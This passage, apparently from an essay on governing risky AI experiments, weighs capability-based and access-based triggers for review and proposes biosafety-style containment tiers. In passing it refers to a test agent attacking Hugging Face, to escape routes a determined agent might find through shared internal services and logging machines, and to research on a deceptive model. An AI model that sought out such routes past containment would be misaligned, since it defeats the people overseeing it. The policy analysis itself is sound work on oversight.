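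A trigger based on a model's capabilities follows the danger more closely but, like Amodei's capability thresholds, requires a trained model to test. Forecasts from smaller models could help before training begins. The trigger would also cover too much work inside a frontier laboratory, where staff use the strongest model for almost everything, because asking the model to summarise a research paper would require the same review as asking it to attack a server.

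The access trigger would be the simplest to inspect, but it would needlessly cover a weak program that collects web pages for a dataset. More seriously, it would not cover the hacking test, and it might not have covered the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. To cover such tests, the law would have to include any route that a determined agent might find, such as shared internal services and the machines that keep logs. Inspectors would then have to try to break through the barrier instead of reading a list of connections.

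The triggers work better when combined in the order that biologists use. A laboratory would first rate the most capable model in an experiment, as it would assign a germ to a risk group. It would then consider the tools, the possible routes out and the amount of supervision to decide what containment the work needed and who had to approve it. The hacking test would need strong containment and an outside reviewer. The overnight agent could run under limits that a reviewer had approved in advance. For the large training run, the company would report it at the start and test the model at intervals. The researchers with the deceptive model would only have to notify a local committee, unless they wanted to repeat the experiment with a frontier model.

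The efficiency trial would be exempt. That is the right result if only immediate danger is considered, but no reviewer could know beforehand whether the new schedule would halve the compute that every later model needed.
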